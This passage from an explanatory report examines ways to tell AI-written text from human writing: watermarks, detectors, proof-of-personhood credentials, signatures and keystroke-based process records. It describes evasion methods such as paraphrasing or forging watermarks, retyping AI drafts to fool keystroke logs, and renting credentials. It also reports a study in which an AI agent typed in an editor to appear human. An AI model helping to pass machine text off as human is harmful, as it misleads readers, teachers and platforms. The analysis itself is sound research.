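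A detector's false positive rate depends on whose writing it checks. A watermark's false positive rate follows from the random splits, so a second-language student's plain prose should contain no more green words than a novelist's. The watermark's reader has to count each repeated word pair only once, or a favorite phrase could skew the result. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* adds that the operator and the reader of a watermark cooperate, whereas a detector works against developers who are trying to make their models write more like people.

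Google has built its own watermark, SynthID, into its commercial AI products. Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the text version in *Nature* in 2024. It uses a knockout tournament instead of a green list. The program draws several candidates for the next word from the model's probabilities. In each round, it uses the key and the preceding words to give every remaining candidate a pseudorandom score. It then compares the candidates in pairs, advances the higher scorer, breaks ties at random, and writes the final winner. High-scoring words therefore appear more often than they would by chance, and anyone with the key can detect this by averaging the scores. Google tried the scheme on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, and users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally.

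### Where watermarks fail

A short text has too few words for a reliable count. If 65% of the words are green, as in the example above, z is 0.3 × √T. At 200 words that is 4.2, but at 50 words it is only 2.1, which about one in 60 unmarked texts would reach by chance. The mark is also weak in predictable text of any length, because the model has few plausible words to choose from. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* gives the example of computer code, which typically carries a weaker mark than a story from the same model.

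Rewriting weakens the watermark. Changing a word also changes the split for the following word, so one edit can spoil the count for both. Suppose a third of the surplus survives and the green share drops from 65% to 55%. A 200-word text then has a z of 1.4, too low to show that it was watermarked. Getting back to 4.2 would take 1,800 words, nine times as many, because the signal is a third as strong and the required length follows the 1/TV² rule. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which paraphrasing weakened a watermark without erasing it, so it could still be detected given enough text. Sadasivan and colleagues rewrote passages of about 300 tokens, which may have been too short for the watermark to be detected.

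An operator can guard against rewriting by keeping a copy of everything its model writes. Anyone with a suspicious text could then check those records for a passage with nearly the same meaning. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a 2023 test by Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues in which this method still worked with 15 million stored texts. The method requires the operator to store private conversations and let outsiders search them in some form.

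People can also forge a watermark. An attacker can send a model many prompts to learn which words it favors after which others, then write text by hand that passes the test. An easier method is to take a watermarked passage and insert a "not". The altered passage will still test positive because designers want a watermark to survive small edits, whereas a digital signature breaks if anyone changes a character. A positive result is therefore good evidence that a watermarked model wrote most of the wording, but much weaker evidence that it wrote any particular sentence.

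All this applies only to text from operators who add a watermark, and some may decline to. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that define a model, and anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Someone who finds no watermark can't tell whether a person wrote the text, a model without a watermark generated it, or somebody paraphrased watermarked text.

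*From Forensics to Ecosystems* concludes that watermarks are a poor way to judge single texts but a better way to measure how much AI text a whole platform or archive contains. It compares this to testing wastewater for a disease. The count would miss AI text that has no watermark, so somebody would have to estimate that share by other means and correct for it.

### Which laws require a mark

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating text, audio, images or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way that lets others detect it as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. The Act set August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027. Tools that only help with standard editing, or that don't substantially alter what the user put in,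 are exempt. Anyone who publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The Act does not prescribe a technique. In December 2025 the Commission published a first draft of a voluntary code of practice. The draft combined several methods, including signed metadata and watermarks, on the grounds that none is sufficient alone.

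China's labeling measures, which took effect in September 2025, also cover text. Chatbots and writing services must display a notice in the text or the surrounding interface and put a hidden label in the metadata of the files they produce. The measures encourage but do not require watermarks in the content itself. Someone who copies a single paragraph usually copies neither required label.

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text. The legislature postponed its start from January to August 2026. President Biden ordered federal agencies in 2023 to develop standards for labeling AI content, but the Trump administration revoked the order.

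A user who wants unmarked text can probably find it, and a single large supplier that doesn't mark its output greatly raises the share of AI text among texts with no detectable mark. Among 1,000 texts, half of them AI-written, a reader with all the detection keys finds 450 AI texts if every supplier marks its output and 90% of the marks survive. That leaves 50 AI texts among the other 550, or 9%. If a supplier with 40% of the market doesn't take part, the reader finds only 270, which leaves 230 among the other 730, or 32%. These figures assume that nobody changes supplier, but the people with the strongest reason to hide their use of AI would be the first to switch, so marks would mostly identify users who had no reason to conceal it.

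### Rewritten text from unseen models

Since marks depend on cooperation, optimists need detectors that work without it, including on rewritten text from models released after the detector. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts that a scientific journal had published before ChatGPT. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points, then wrote a new one from those points. They trained detectors on the rewrites and set each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

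A detector trained on a model's rewrites caught nearly all of that model's rewrites. A detector trained only on rewrites from the same company's earlier models still caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 models, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. Those two models' vocabulary had shifted most from that of their predecessors.

Adding more training data only partly solved the problem. The researchers ran 23 detectors, one for each model, and flagged any abstract that set off at least one. This caught almost all the AI-written abstracts, but it also flagged 12% of human ones. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some of them.

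Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram 3.3.2, a version the company has since retired. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. The share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, with no clear trend from older to newer models. On this evidence, a flag from a good detector is strong evidence that AI wrote or rewrote a text, but unflagged text may still be AI-written.

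General-purpose models may detect AI writing better, since they don't have to be retrained for each new model that produces it. In the test by Desai and colleagues, the three strongest models that read all the texts recognized 81 to 83% of the human texts that a model had polished or rewritten, and wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of purely human ones. Some of the texts they missed had been edited so lightly that many people would still call them human writing. But most of the collections of texts came from public benchmarks, and the researchers did not separate out rewrites by models that the detecting models could not have encountered before.

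In a convincing test, researchers would freeze a detector before a new model comes out, then run it on that model's rewrites mixed with new human writing from students, second-language writers and professionals. The optimists would be proved right if the detector caught nine in ten rewrites, flagged no more than one in a thousand human texts, and did the same after each of the next several model releases.

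## Certifying the person: proof-of-personhood schemes

A platform that can't tell whether a person wrote a post can still check whether a person holds the account. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with digital credentials that show their holder is a real person without revealing which person. The check ignores the text itself, so it would work just as well if human and AI writing were identical. It relies instead on AI systems being unable to turn up in person at an office or break modern cryptography.

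Some of the deception that worries platforms involves no AI text. Adler and colleagues describe a political operator whose AI accounts only repost what real people have written. A perfect AI-text detector would not flag those posts, although the apparent support for them is fake. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a public consultation on net neutrality by the US Federal Communications Commission. To learn what the public thought, the commission needed to know how many people had commented, regardless of what software they had used to write.

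### One credential per person, one pseudonym per service

Adler and colleagues set two requirements. First, an issuer may give each person at most one credential and must limit theft and transfer, either by making credentials expire or by periodically checking that the original holder still has them. Second, the credential must give its holder a separate pseudonym at each service, so that services can't link one person's accounts even if they pool their records with the issuer's.

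The paper sketches a design that would meet both requirements:

1. The applicant shows the issuer a document or appears in person, and the issuer checks that this person has not already had a credential from it.
2. The applicant's phone creates a pair of matching keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the public key goes on the issuer's list of valid keys. The issuer records that it has accepted this person's passport number, but not which key on the list belongs to that person.
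3. When a service asks for proof of personhood, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that a claim is true. The claim here is that the phone holds a private key matching some public key on the list.
4. The phone also puts the private key and the service's name through a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The result is the holder's pseudonym at that service.

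In each round of a simple zero-knowledge proof, the phone commits to a random number, and the service then asks one of two questions about it. Someone with the private key can answer either question, but an impostor can prepare for only one and so fails half the time. After 20 rounds, the impostor's chance of passing them all is about one in a million. Each answer looks like a random number, so the service learns nothing about the key. Practical systems compress the exchange into a single message.

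The pseudonym lets a forum enforce a ban. If a banned user tries to open a new account, their phone computes the same pseudonym from their key and the forum recognizes it. At a different forum the same key produces an unrelated pseudonym, so the ban has no effect there. But a replacement key produces new pseudonyms everywhere. An issuer that readily replaces credentials reported lost therefore lets banned users back in, while a strict issuer locks out people who really have lost their phones.

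Cryptographers have worked on anonymous credentials since the 1980s, and the pseudonym trick resembles a method for stopping people from spending a digital coin twice. The theory of personhood credentials is newer, and *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) has only recently begun to give it a rigorous foundation.

### Documents, bodies and acquaintances

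The issuer needs a "root of trust" to check that an applicant is a new person, because the cryptography can't establish this. Adler and colleagues compare three options.

Government documents are the easiest basis for a proof-of-personhood scheme. Many passports contain a chip with signed data that a phone can read, so even a private issuer can check them. Few people can get several passports, although someone with two nationalities may have two. But about 850 million people have no official identity document.

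Nearly everyone has fingerprints and irises, and an issuer can compare each new scan with all earlier ones to detect anyone who registers twice. But the scans are very sensitive data, and nobody can replace an iris after a leak. Users also have to trust that the scanner has no back door, which is hard to verify from outside.

An issuer can also rely on members to vouch for people they know. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) review such schemes in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* and object that systems built on statements signed by trusted third parties create no new source of legitimacy. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists but poor evidence that they haven't enrolled before, because a person with two separate circles of friends may be able to collect a credential from each. The personhood credentials paper has 32 authors, who disagree about which root is best.

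### The price of ten thousand accounts

Many sites still try to keep bots out with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, notes that by 2010 people were solving them for hire at as little as a dollar per thousand, and that programs now solve them too. At that price, an attacker who wants 10,000 fake accounts on a site with no other barrier would pay about 10 dollars.

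Suppose instead that the site allows one account per personhood credential, and that the attacker can rent a credential from a real person for 20 dollars. The price is an assumption, but the example shows how the attacker's cost depends on the site's rules.

| The site's rule | People the attacker must recruit | Cost of 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA only | none | $10 |
| One account per credential, one issuer accepted | 10,000 | $200,000 |
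| One account per credential, three issuers accepted, and each person rents out all three credentials for $20 | 3,334 | $66,680 |
| One issuer accepted, and the attacker must pay each person again every month for a year | 10,000 | $2.4 million |

If the site bans half the accounts, replacing them takes another 5,000 people and 100,000 dollars. Recruiting that many people without attracting attention may be harder than paying them.

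The attacker can also save money by using each rented credential to open an account at every service that accepts it. The same 10,000 people could then provide 50,000 accounts across five platforms, at 4 dollars per account. The platforms couldn't discover the overlap from the credentials, because the scheme prevents them from linking accounts.

The scheme hardly affects small operations. Someone running ten fake accounts would pay 200 dollars, and someone posting AI text from a single account would use their own credential and pay nothing. The scheme limits how many accounts one person can run but doesn't affect whether people use AI to write their posts.

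### World and the Orb

The largest scheme is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. Two of the personhood credentials paper's three lead authors worked at OpenAI, though the paper says it endorses no particular system. World's device, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises to check that the person has not enrolled before. The person then receives a World ID on their phone.

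World set out to scan a billion people, according to Gil's *Layoffs Reportedly Hit Sam Altman's Creepy Eyeball-Scanning Startup* (2026), which also reports job cuts at its parent company, Tools for Humanity. World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, and Porcelli gives its latest count as about 18 million verified people, less than 2% of that goal. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), World has struggled to persuade everyday users to sign up. In April 2026 it announced a separate World ID app for logging in to other services and opened its protocol to any app.

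In October 2026 World turned to employers and banks. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes its product for the video service Zoom. The product compares the Orb's photograph of a participant with a new selfie and the video feed. If all three match, the participant gets a "Human" badge that lasts 24 hours by default. Tools for Humanity presented this as part of a package for banks and other financial firms, but named no bank as a customer. The first partners include Bain Capital and Pantera Capital. Pantera and Bain's cryptocurrency arm had already bought World's digital token, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand.

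Regulators and courts have acted against World in several countries. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in May 2024, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". A year later, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had gathered there, and in October 2025 the Philippine privacy commission told it to cease and desist. Torpey lists interventions in other countries, including Spain, Portugal and Indonesia, though Adler and colleagues note that some early restrictions were later lifted.

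World's defense is mostly technical. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the system keeps no central database of individuals and encrypts identities so that the company can't read them. This partly answers Hong Kong's objection, but not the Kenyan and Philippine rulings, which found that consent was invalid because World had offered people tokens in return for a scan.

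### Government wallets

The European Union is preparing a public alternative. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 24, 2026. The wallet is a phone app holding an official identity record that is unique within that state. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 member states would miss the deadline. A Latvian official has since said that practically no country will be ready, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

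As it stands, the wallet isn't a personhood credential, because sites that are shown the same identity record can link the visits, and only registered organizations may ask for the record. Porcelli proposes putting one registered issuer between the wallet and the sites. The issuer checks the wallet and signs a limited number of random tokens with a "blind signature", which lets it sign them without seeing them. The browser then gives one token to each site. The token shows that some person is behind the visit, and the issuer can't recognize it even if the site shares it.

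However, the issuer can't yet enforce the limit on tokens. It would count them against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, but current wallet designs let users delete a pseudonym and make another, so one person could keep getting more tokens. The wallet's designers regard a pseudonym with an enforceable limit as necessary in the long run, but no wallet has one.

### Rented and coerced credentials

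Idena provides a real test of account rental. The blockchain network launched in 2019 and aimed to give each person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards. Members all had to solve puzzles at the same moment every one to three weeks, so hardly anyone could maintain several accounts. They earned 2 to 14 dollars a round. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found in *Compressed to 0* that bots failed to create fake accounts during the study period. Idena also discouraged outright sales by locking up a fifth of each member's earnings. A seller could withdraw that money after the sale, which destroyed the account.

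So operators hired people instead of buying their accounts. These people solved the puzzles, gave the operator their keys and at best received a share of the rewards. Twenty-three operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts by May 2022, and three of them controlled about 19%. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman held its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

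Adler and colleagues reply that limiting each person to one credential keeps the supply small and makes people reluctant to part with their only one. They also recommend expiry dates or repeated checks. World already has such a check. *BioBind* (2026) describes how World's app compares the user's face with the enrolled one on the phone, and how a draft alternative would do so on a cloud server with access to the raw images.

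Repeated checks work well against thieves and against buyers who never meet the seller again. They work less well against rental, because someone who willingly rents out their credential will look into the camera whenever the operator asks, and so will someone acting under threat. Idena's members repeated its check every few weeks, and the operators paid them to do it. Idena paid for every account, which made accounts worth collecting. A credential that earns nothing should attract fewer operators, but an account that can spread a scam is valuable even without such payments. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that the guarantees of systems like World ID hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share their credentials and automated agents can't generate them.

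Privacy makes rental harder to police. Idena's transactions were on a blockchain, so Ohlhaver and colleagues could look for suspicious patterns in them. In a scheme with unlinkable pseudonyms, neither the issuer nor the platforms could tell from the credentials that one operator was running thousands of them.

### Exclusion, power and anonymity

Critics also worry about people who can't get a credential, such as refugees without papers. Adler and colleagues answer that platforms should accept credentials from several kinds of issuer and keep their basic service open to everyone. They also point out that a personhood credential may be easier to get than the digital identity that many services already demand. But an optional credential can become compulsory in practice, because unverified accounts look more suspicious as more people verify. Adler and colleagues themselves warn that readers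 may discount what unverified people write, or even dismiss it as disinformation.

An issuer also gains power over its users. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. The proposed remedies are audits, open software and competition between issuers. In Porcelli's design, sites stop accepting a dishonest issuer once it is removed from a shared list, but whoever maintains the list could shut out an honest issuer the same way.

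Competition has a cost of its own, because the limits of the issuers add up. If a site accepts several issuers and issuer i allows each person kᵢ identities, the most identities one person can have there is:

k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ

If three issuers each give a person one credential, that person can open three accounts. Adler and colleagues accept this because three accounts are far less useful to an attacker than a hundred. They suggest that a site could choose issuers whose members don't overlap, such as two states that each enroll only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check with each other whether an applicant has already used it. But some people will have chosen one issuer to avoid dealing with another. A single issuer gives the tightest limit but also has the most power, and no arrangement avoids that trade-off.

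Users can lose their anonymity for reasons unrelated to the credential. Sites can still link visits through network addresses and browser details, and a dishonest site could ask users to upload a passport "to renew" their credential. Writing style may also identify people, as it did many of the peer reviewers in Desai and colleagues' test. Someone who has published a lot under their own name could be recognizable from a few paragraphs, even with perfectly unlinkable pseudonyms. The credential itself adds no new link, whereas giving a platform a photograph of a driving license does.

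### A verified person can paste AI text

Even a scheme without any of these faults wouldn't show who wrote a text. The holder of a credential can copy a chatbot's answer into a post, and the proof of personhood will still be valid. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect some people to post misleading AI text from verified accounts or to hand such an account to an AI agent, a program that acts online by itself. A platform that wanted to forbid this would have to guess from signs such as activity at all hours. The scheme wouldn't help a teacher, who already knows that her student is a real person.

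In March 2026, World announced AgentKit, a toolkit that lets verified people delegate their World ID to AI agents, according to nocash.ro's *World launches tool to verify humans behind AI shopping agents* (2026). *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that the banking package also includes agent verification. Adler and colleagues had listed such delegation among the benefits of personhood credentials. A marketplace could admit shopping agents and still suspend the person behind one that cheats.

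But delegation weakens what the proof shows. When only people could present it, a reader could infer that someone had been at the keyboard, but once agents can present it too, the reader knows only that someone risks losing their access over what the agent does. Porcelli's design deliberately treats a person's program the same as the person, so no site could tell them apart. A forum that admitted 10,000 verified accounts from one honest issuer could be confident that 10,000 real people had enrolled, but AI could still have written every post.

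## Certifying the writing: signatures and process records

Knowing that a real person holds an account doesn't reveal how that person's posts were written. Schnell ends *Who Wrote This?* by arguing that anyone who needs to know how a text was written should preserve evidence during the writing, because afterwards it may be too late. If one student composes an essay and another retypes the same text from a chatbot, they hand in identical files. Drafts, logs or a witness could show which student composed the essay, but only if someone arranged for them in advance.

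An OpenAI model suggested early structures and titles for Schnell's own paper and wrote parts of the early drafts. Schnell chose the problem, rejected or corrected claims, rewrote most sections and had two models criticize the result. Readers couldn't have worked this out from the prose, and they have only Schnell's word for it. Schemes for certifying writing differ mainly in how much evidence they add to the writer's word.

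### How a digital signature works

A digital signature is a number that ties a text to a secret key:

1. The writer's software puts the text through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed size, called the hash. Changing one comma produces an entirely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same one.
2. The software combines the hash with the writer's private key, a secret number, to produce the signature.
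3. The reader's software hashes the text it received. It then uses the writer's public key, which anyone may know, to check the signature against that hash.

RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, works even with tiny numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the hash is 4, the writer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. The reader computes 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone had altered the text, its hash would be a different number, such as 9, and the check would fail. Anyone can work out this private key by splitting 33 into 3 × 11, so real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to split in a reasonable time.

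A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these words. Linking the key to a name takes a further step, such as a certificate from an employer or publisher. A trusted time-stamp adds a date by which the text existed, which C2PA calls "proof of existence" in its guidance for software developers. A text time-stamped in 2021 can't have come from ChatGPT, which was released later. Without a date that early, the signature is no evidence of who composed the words, because signing software accepts any text, including a pasted chatbot answer.

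### Signed history in files and in plain text

In the C2PA standard, the signed record of a file's origin and edits is called a "manifest". C2PA's *Content Credentials* credits two industry groups, Project Origin and the Content Authenticity Initiative, with helping to shape the standard. News organizations take part in both, mostly to protect photographs and video. A camera can sign a picture when it is taken, but writing has no equivalent moment of capture. Even a record of someone's keystrokes doesn't show where the words came from. A signature from a newspaper or bank helps readers detect impostors, but it doesn't show who or what drafted the text.

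Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard allows a manifest to be stored in a web page's code, in a comment block in a structured file, or as a string of invisible characters in ordinary text, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Ordinary text needs the invisible characters because it has no obvious place for a manifest. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, explain this method to the committee that maintains Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Unicode has 256 variation selectors, invisible characters that normally determine which of two forms the preceding character takes. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each byte of the manifest can be written as one selector. A 5,000-byte manifest would therefore add about 5,000 characters, roughly the length of an 800-word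 article.

These characters survive ordinary copying and pasting, but someone who copies a single paragraph either leaves the manifest behind or brings along a signature that no longer matches the text. Retyping the text removes the manifest, as does any program that deletes unusual characters. Constable and Hadley object that the method breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors, and they point out that Unicode has deprecated or abandoned several earlier ways of hiding such information in text. They expected Microsoft to argue that plain text should fall outside the EU's marking requirement. C2PA also lets publishers keep manifests in a separate online store, but then the reader's software has to be able to find that store.

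Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *The Verification Crisis*, asked 21 disinformation experts to rate five countermeasures. Detection software came last, at about 3.4 out of 7. The experts favored provenance standards and regulation, despite the obstacles to introducing them. The sample was small and mostly European, and the question covered images, audio and video as well as text.

### Five kinds of process record

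A signature can also cover a process record, which is evidence gathered while the text is being written. The table ranks the common kinds of record by how much effort it takes to get around them.

| Record | What it adds | Cheapest way around it | Cost to an honest writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A named person who is liable if it is false | Lying | A form, sometimes a fee |
| Saved drafts | Dated earlier versions | Having a model write the drafts too | Keeping rough work and showing it to strangers |
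| Keystroke log | The order and timing of every edit | Retyping a machine draft | Continuous recording of typing, pauses and false starts |
| Locked-down device | No other programs or websites on that machine | Reading from a second device | Unfamiliar software, sometimes a camera |
| Supervised writing | A witness | Memorizing a text beforehand | Travel, a fixed time, and pressure |

This order is rough. For example, drafts that the writer has discussed with an editor for two years are better evidence than a keystroke log recorded without supervision.

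### Declarations and the Human Authored marks

The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, runs the best-known declaration scheme. It piloted its Human Authored mark with members from January 2025 and opened it in March 2026 to every author with a book published in the United States. Its *Human Authored FAQ* allows only a trivial amount of AI-generated text. Authors may use word-level corrections from a spelling or grammar checker but may not have a model rewrite whole sentences. The rules on ideas are less clear. The Guild announced at the launch that using AI for research, brainstorming or outlining doesn't disqualify a book, but the FAQ permits outlining only "at a very high level" and puts AI-developed characters and plots outside the spirit of the program.

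Authors certify their own books. They verify their identity, sign a license agreement and, if they are not members, pay 10 dollars per title. Each book gets a number in a public database, and an author may register ten titles a year without special permission. Certifying 1,000 machine-written books in a year would therefore require 100 verified identities and up to 10,000 dollars. These requirements would hinder a book mill but would not stop an author from certifying a single AI-written novel.

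The Guild doesn't check the books, because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text. It relies on the threat of damages for breach of license and trademark infringement, and it compares this to publishing contracts, in which authors promise that a book is their own and publishers don't verify it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a reader can expose plagiarism by finding the original, but undisclosed AI use leaves no original to find. If the text itself can't show that AI was used, the Guild would need a chat log, a witness or a confession.

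Uptake is modest but growing. Guild members had certified thousands of books by the public launch. Britain's Society of Authors started a sister scheme the same month, and Dillon (2026), in *Human Authored*, reports that it drew more than 1,400 authors and 2,000 books in just under six months. The Writers' Union of Canada followed in late November. Someone who worked on the Canadian program complains in a post on the blog The Book (and Bird) Room, *What "Human Authored" Means… to Humans* (2026), that critics mostly demand absolute proof. One of the first questions about the program was how the union would verify that people use the label honestly.

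Books by People, a British startup, certifies publishers instead of individual books. Publishers Weekly (2025) describes its method as combining human evaluation, text analysis and a review of the editorial process, and names four small publishers as founding partners. If wording can't show whether a person or an AI wrote a text, the text analysis adds little. The editorial review would still help, because an editor who has seen a manuscript through several rounds knows something about how it developed.

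### Drafts and writing histories

Several products now collect drafts automatically. Grammarly Authorship labels text as typed, pasted or AI-assisted within the applications it supports and lets a reader replay the writing, according to *Who Asked for This?* (2026). Turnitin Clarity has students write under rules that their instructor sets, then reports on the process. In *Humanly*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their system of the same name with these two and five others. All eight offer a replay. Going by public documentation, only Humanly signs its report and checks whether a person or a program did the typing, though its developers chose the features to compare.

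A replay is most useful when the writer uses AI openly inside the recorded workspace. *NIRVANA* (2026) collected replays of students writing essays with ChatGPT. One student wrote most of the essay alone and used ChatGPT mainly for grammar, spelling and vocabulary. Another had ChatGPT write the first draft and made minimal edits. A teacher could use these replays to judge both cases under almost any policy on AI use.

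Humanly's replay shows that a writer left the workspace and came back, but not which website or device the writer used in the meantime. The signature protects the report from later changes, but a report on someone who copied from a phone is signed like any other. Zhu and colleagues therefore present the certificate as a record of observed activity, not a verdict on authorship.

### Whether keystrokes separate composing from copying

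Retyping a machine draft can defeat a simple replay of the writing process, so researchers have looked for signs of copying in how people type. People composing text stop to plan, write in short bursts and go back to change things, while people copying it tend to type in long, even runs with few revisions. A 2024 study by Scott Crossley and colleagues used these differences to separate composed essays from transcribed ones with 99% accuracy, according to *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026).

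*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) proposes a measure that should be harder to fake, the correlation between how difficult the next words are and how long the typist pauses before them. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means that the hardest words always follow the longest pauses. Condrey puts it at 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying, but the two ranges come from different groups of people, and no study has yet compared the same writers doing both. In a test based on recordings of 4,971 writers, a classifier using seven features had an AUROC of 0.83 against several kinds of cheating, which means that, given one of each, it would rate a fake above a genuine composition about one time in six. Condrey, whose company works in this field, estimates that a convincing performance would take 30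 to 60 minutes of preparation for a 1,500-word text, about as long as writing the text honestly would take.

*On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, also from 2026, is less encouraging. Condrey found that a program using only typing rhythm could barely distinguish 34 sessions of people retyping AI essays from sessions of people composing. Crossley's team had also looked at revisions, which may explain much of the difference in results. A log of what changed in the text is probably more useful than a log of timing alone.

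Davalos and Zhang tested a cruder form of cheating, in which a writer pastes in nearly a whole document and then edits it. No public collection of such sessions exists, so they simulated 400 and added them to 1,447 real sessions in which writers could accept suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. Their classifier caught almost every simulated paste and wrongly flagged one real session. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation defined cheating by the same sudden jump in text that the classifier looks for, so real cheats would probably evade it more often. The classifier was also poor at distinguishing writers who had accepted few suggestions from those who had accepted more. In the real sessions, 93% of the model's characters stayed in the final text. A writer who accepts a model's sentences one at a time can therefore produce a largely machine-written document with a log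 that looks ordinary.

Software can do the typing too. Zhu and colleagues had an AI agent write in their editor, and their detector flagged 17 of the 20 agent sessions and none of the 17 human ones. With only 17 human sessions, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 16%.

Honest writers can also produce suspicious logs. Davalos and Zhang mention people who draft in another program, dictate, work offline or paste in a teacher's template. Condrey raises the same concern about second-language writers, slow typists, children, people with motor impairments and anyone who uses a phone or a screen reader. Davalos and Zhang conclude that a flag should lead to a conversation about a timeline both sides can see, and should never decide a case.

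The best evidence on how people feel about such logging comes from programming. *I never knew what Provena did* (Tran, Brown and Price, 2026) surveyed 73 students in a course that recorded their keystrokes with Provena, a tool Price designed. Seventy percent would happily keep using it, and some valued having proof of their own work. But only 56% thought they understood what data it collected, and one student feared being flagged for getting the code right on the first try. When students described how to get around the tool, they usually suggested typing out an AI's answer by hand. In an earlier analysis of one project from the course, most of the students whose work instructors found highly suspicious had done this, but they still stood out because they spent little time on the project and typed their code straight through.

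Zhu and colleagues found a similar split between people who read records and people who produce them. Readers of Humanly's certificates rated them 4.36 out of 5 on average for fairness and trustworthiness. Writers rated the system 3.73 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety, and some were uneasy about the detailed recording.

### Locked devices and supervision

A locked-down device blocks other programs and websites, and perhaps pasting. This makes cheating inconvenient, but the writer can still use a phone next to the keyboard. Remote supervision by camera is meant to prevent this, but Tran and colleagues cite a survey by David Balash and others in which most students who had taken remotely supervised exams thought the monitoring of their gaze, mouse and browsing was unnecessary and distracting.

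Writing under supervision provides the strongest evidence of authorship, because it doesn't depend on a machine that the writer controls. Schnell cautions that performance under supervision also reflects time pressure and familiarity with the format. Supervision is also practical only for short pieces, since a 90,000-word novel written at 500 words an hour would need 180 hours of it. Writers of longer works have to rely on drafts, logs and declarations.

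### When unsigned writing looks suspect

The main objection is that people with no record to show may come under suspicion. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* adds that a checker who wants to deter people from stripping signed data must treat its absence as suspicious. As with personhood credentials, the same suspicion can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose 250 of 1,000 texts are AI-written and none of those has a process record. If a tenth of the human writers keep records, AI text makes up 27% of the texts without one. If four-fifths keep them, the share rises to 62.5%, so the remaining human writers look more suspicious even though they have changed nothing.

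Many writers without a signature or process record would have good reasons for not having one. Some dictate, write by hand or share a computer. Others need to stay anonymous, and signing everything with one key would link all their texts. For old manuscripts, nobody can record the writing process after the fact.

Supporters of process records reply that the records can stay voluntary and limited to high-stakes cases. Condrey wants writers to opt in, with no penalty for refusing and alternatives such as an oral defense. Zhu and colleagues reject general monitoring, and the Authors Guild would rather see labels on AI-generated books than on human ones.

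Certification is most realistic where one institution sets the terms in advance for a few people. A literary prize could announce that it will ask finalists for drafts and an interview. If the organizers of the Caine Prize had done this, they would have had better evidence than a detector's score. In an open market, nobody sets the terms. With only a few thousand marked books among millions, a missing mark means little today, but it will count for more as the number of marked books grows. Anyone with power over a writer can also make a process record compulsory. In the course that Tran and colleagues studied, a tenth of each homework grade depended on whether Provena had collected a log.

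## Judging text without relying on its origin

Most readers can't make a writer show drafts or give an interview. People who would stop relying on origin argue that it was only ever a stand-in for accuracy, effort, sincerity and responsibility. Readers who knew that a person had written an article could assume that the writer had put some effort into it, probably believed it, and would have to answer for any mistakes. If AI makes those assumptions unreliable, readers can try to check for the four qualities directly.

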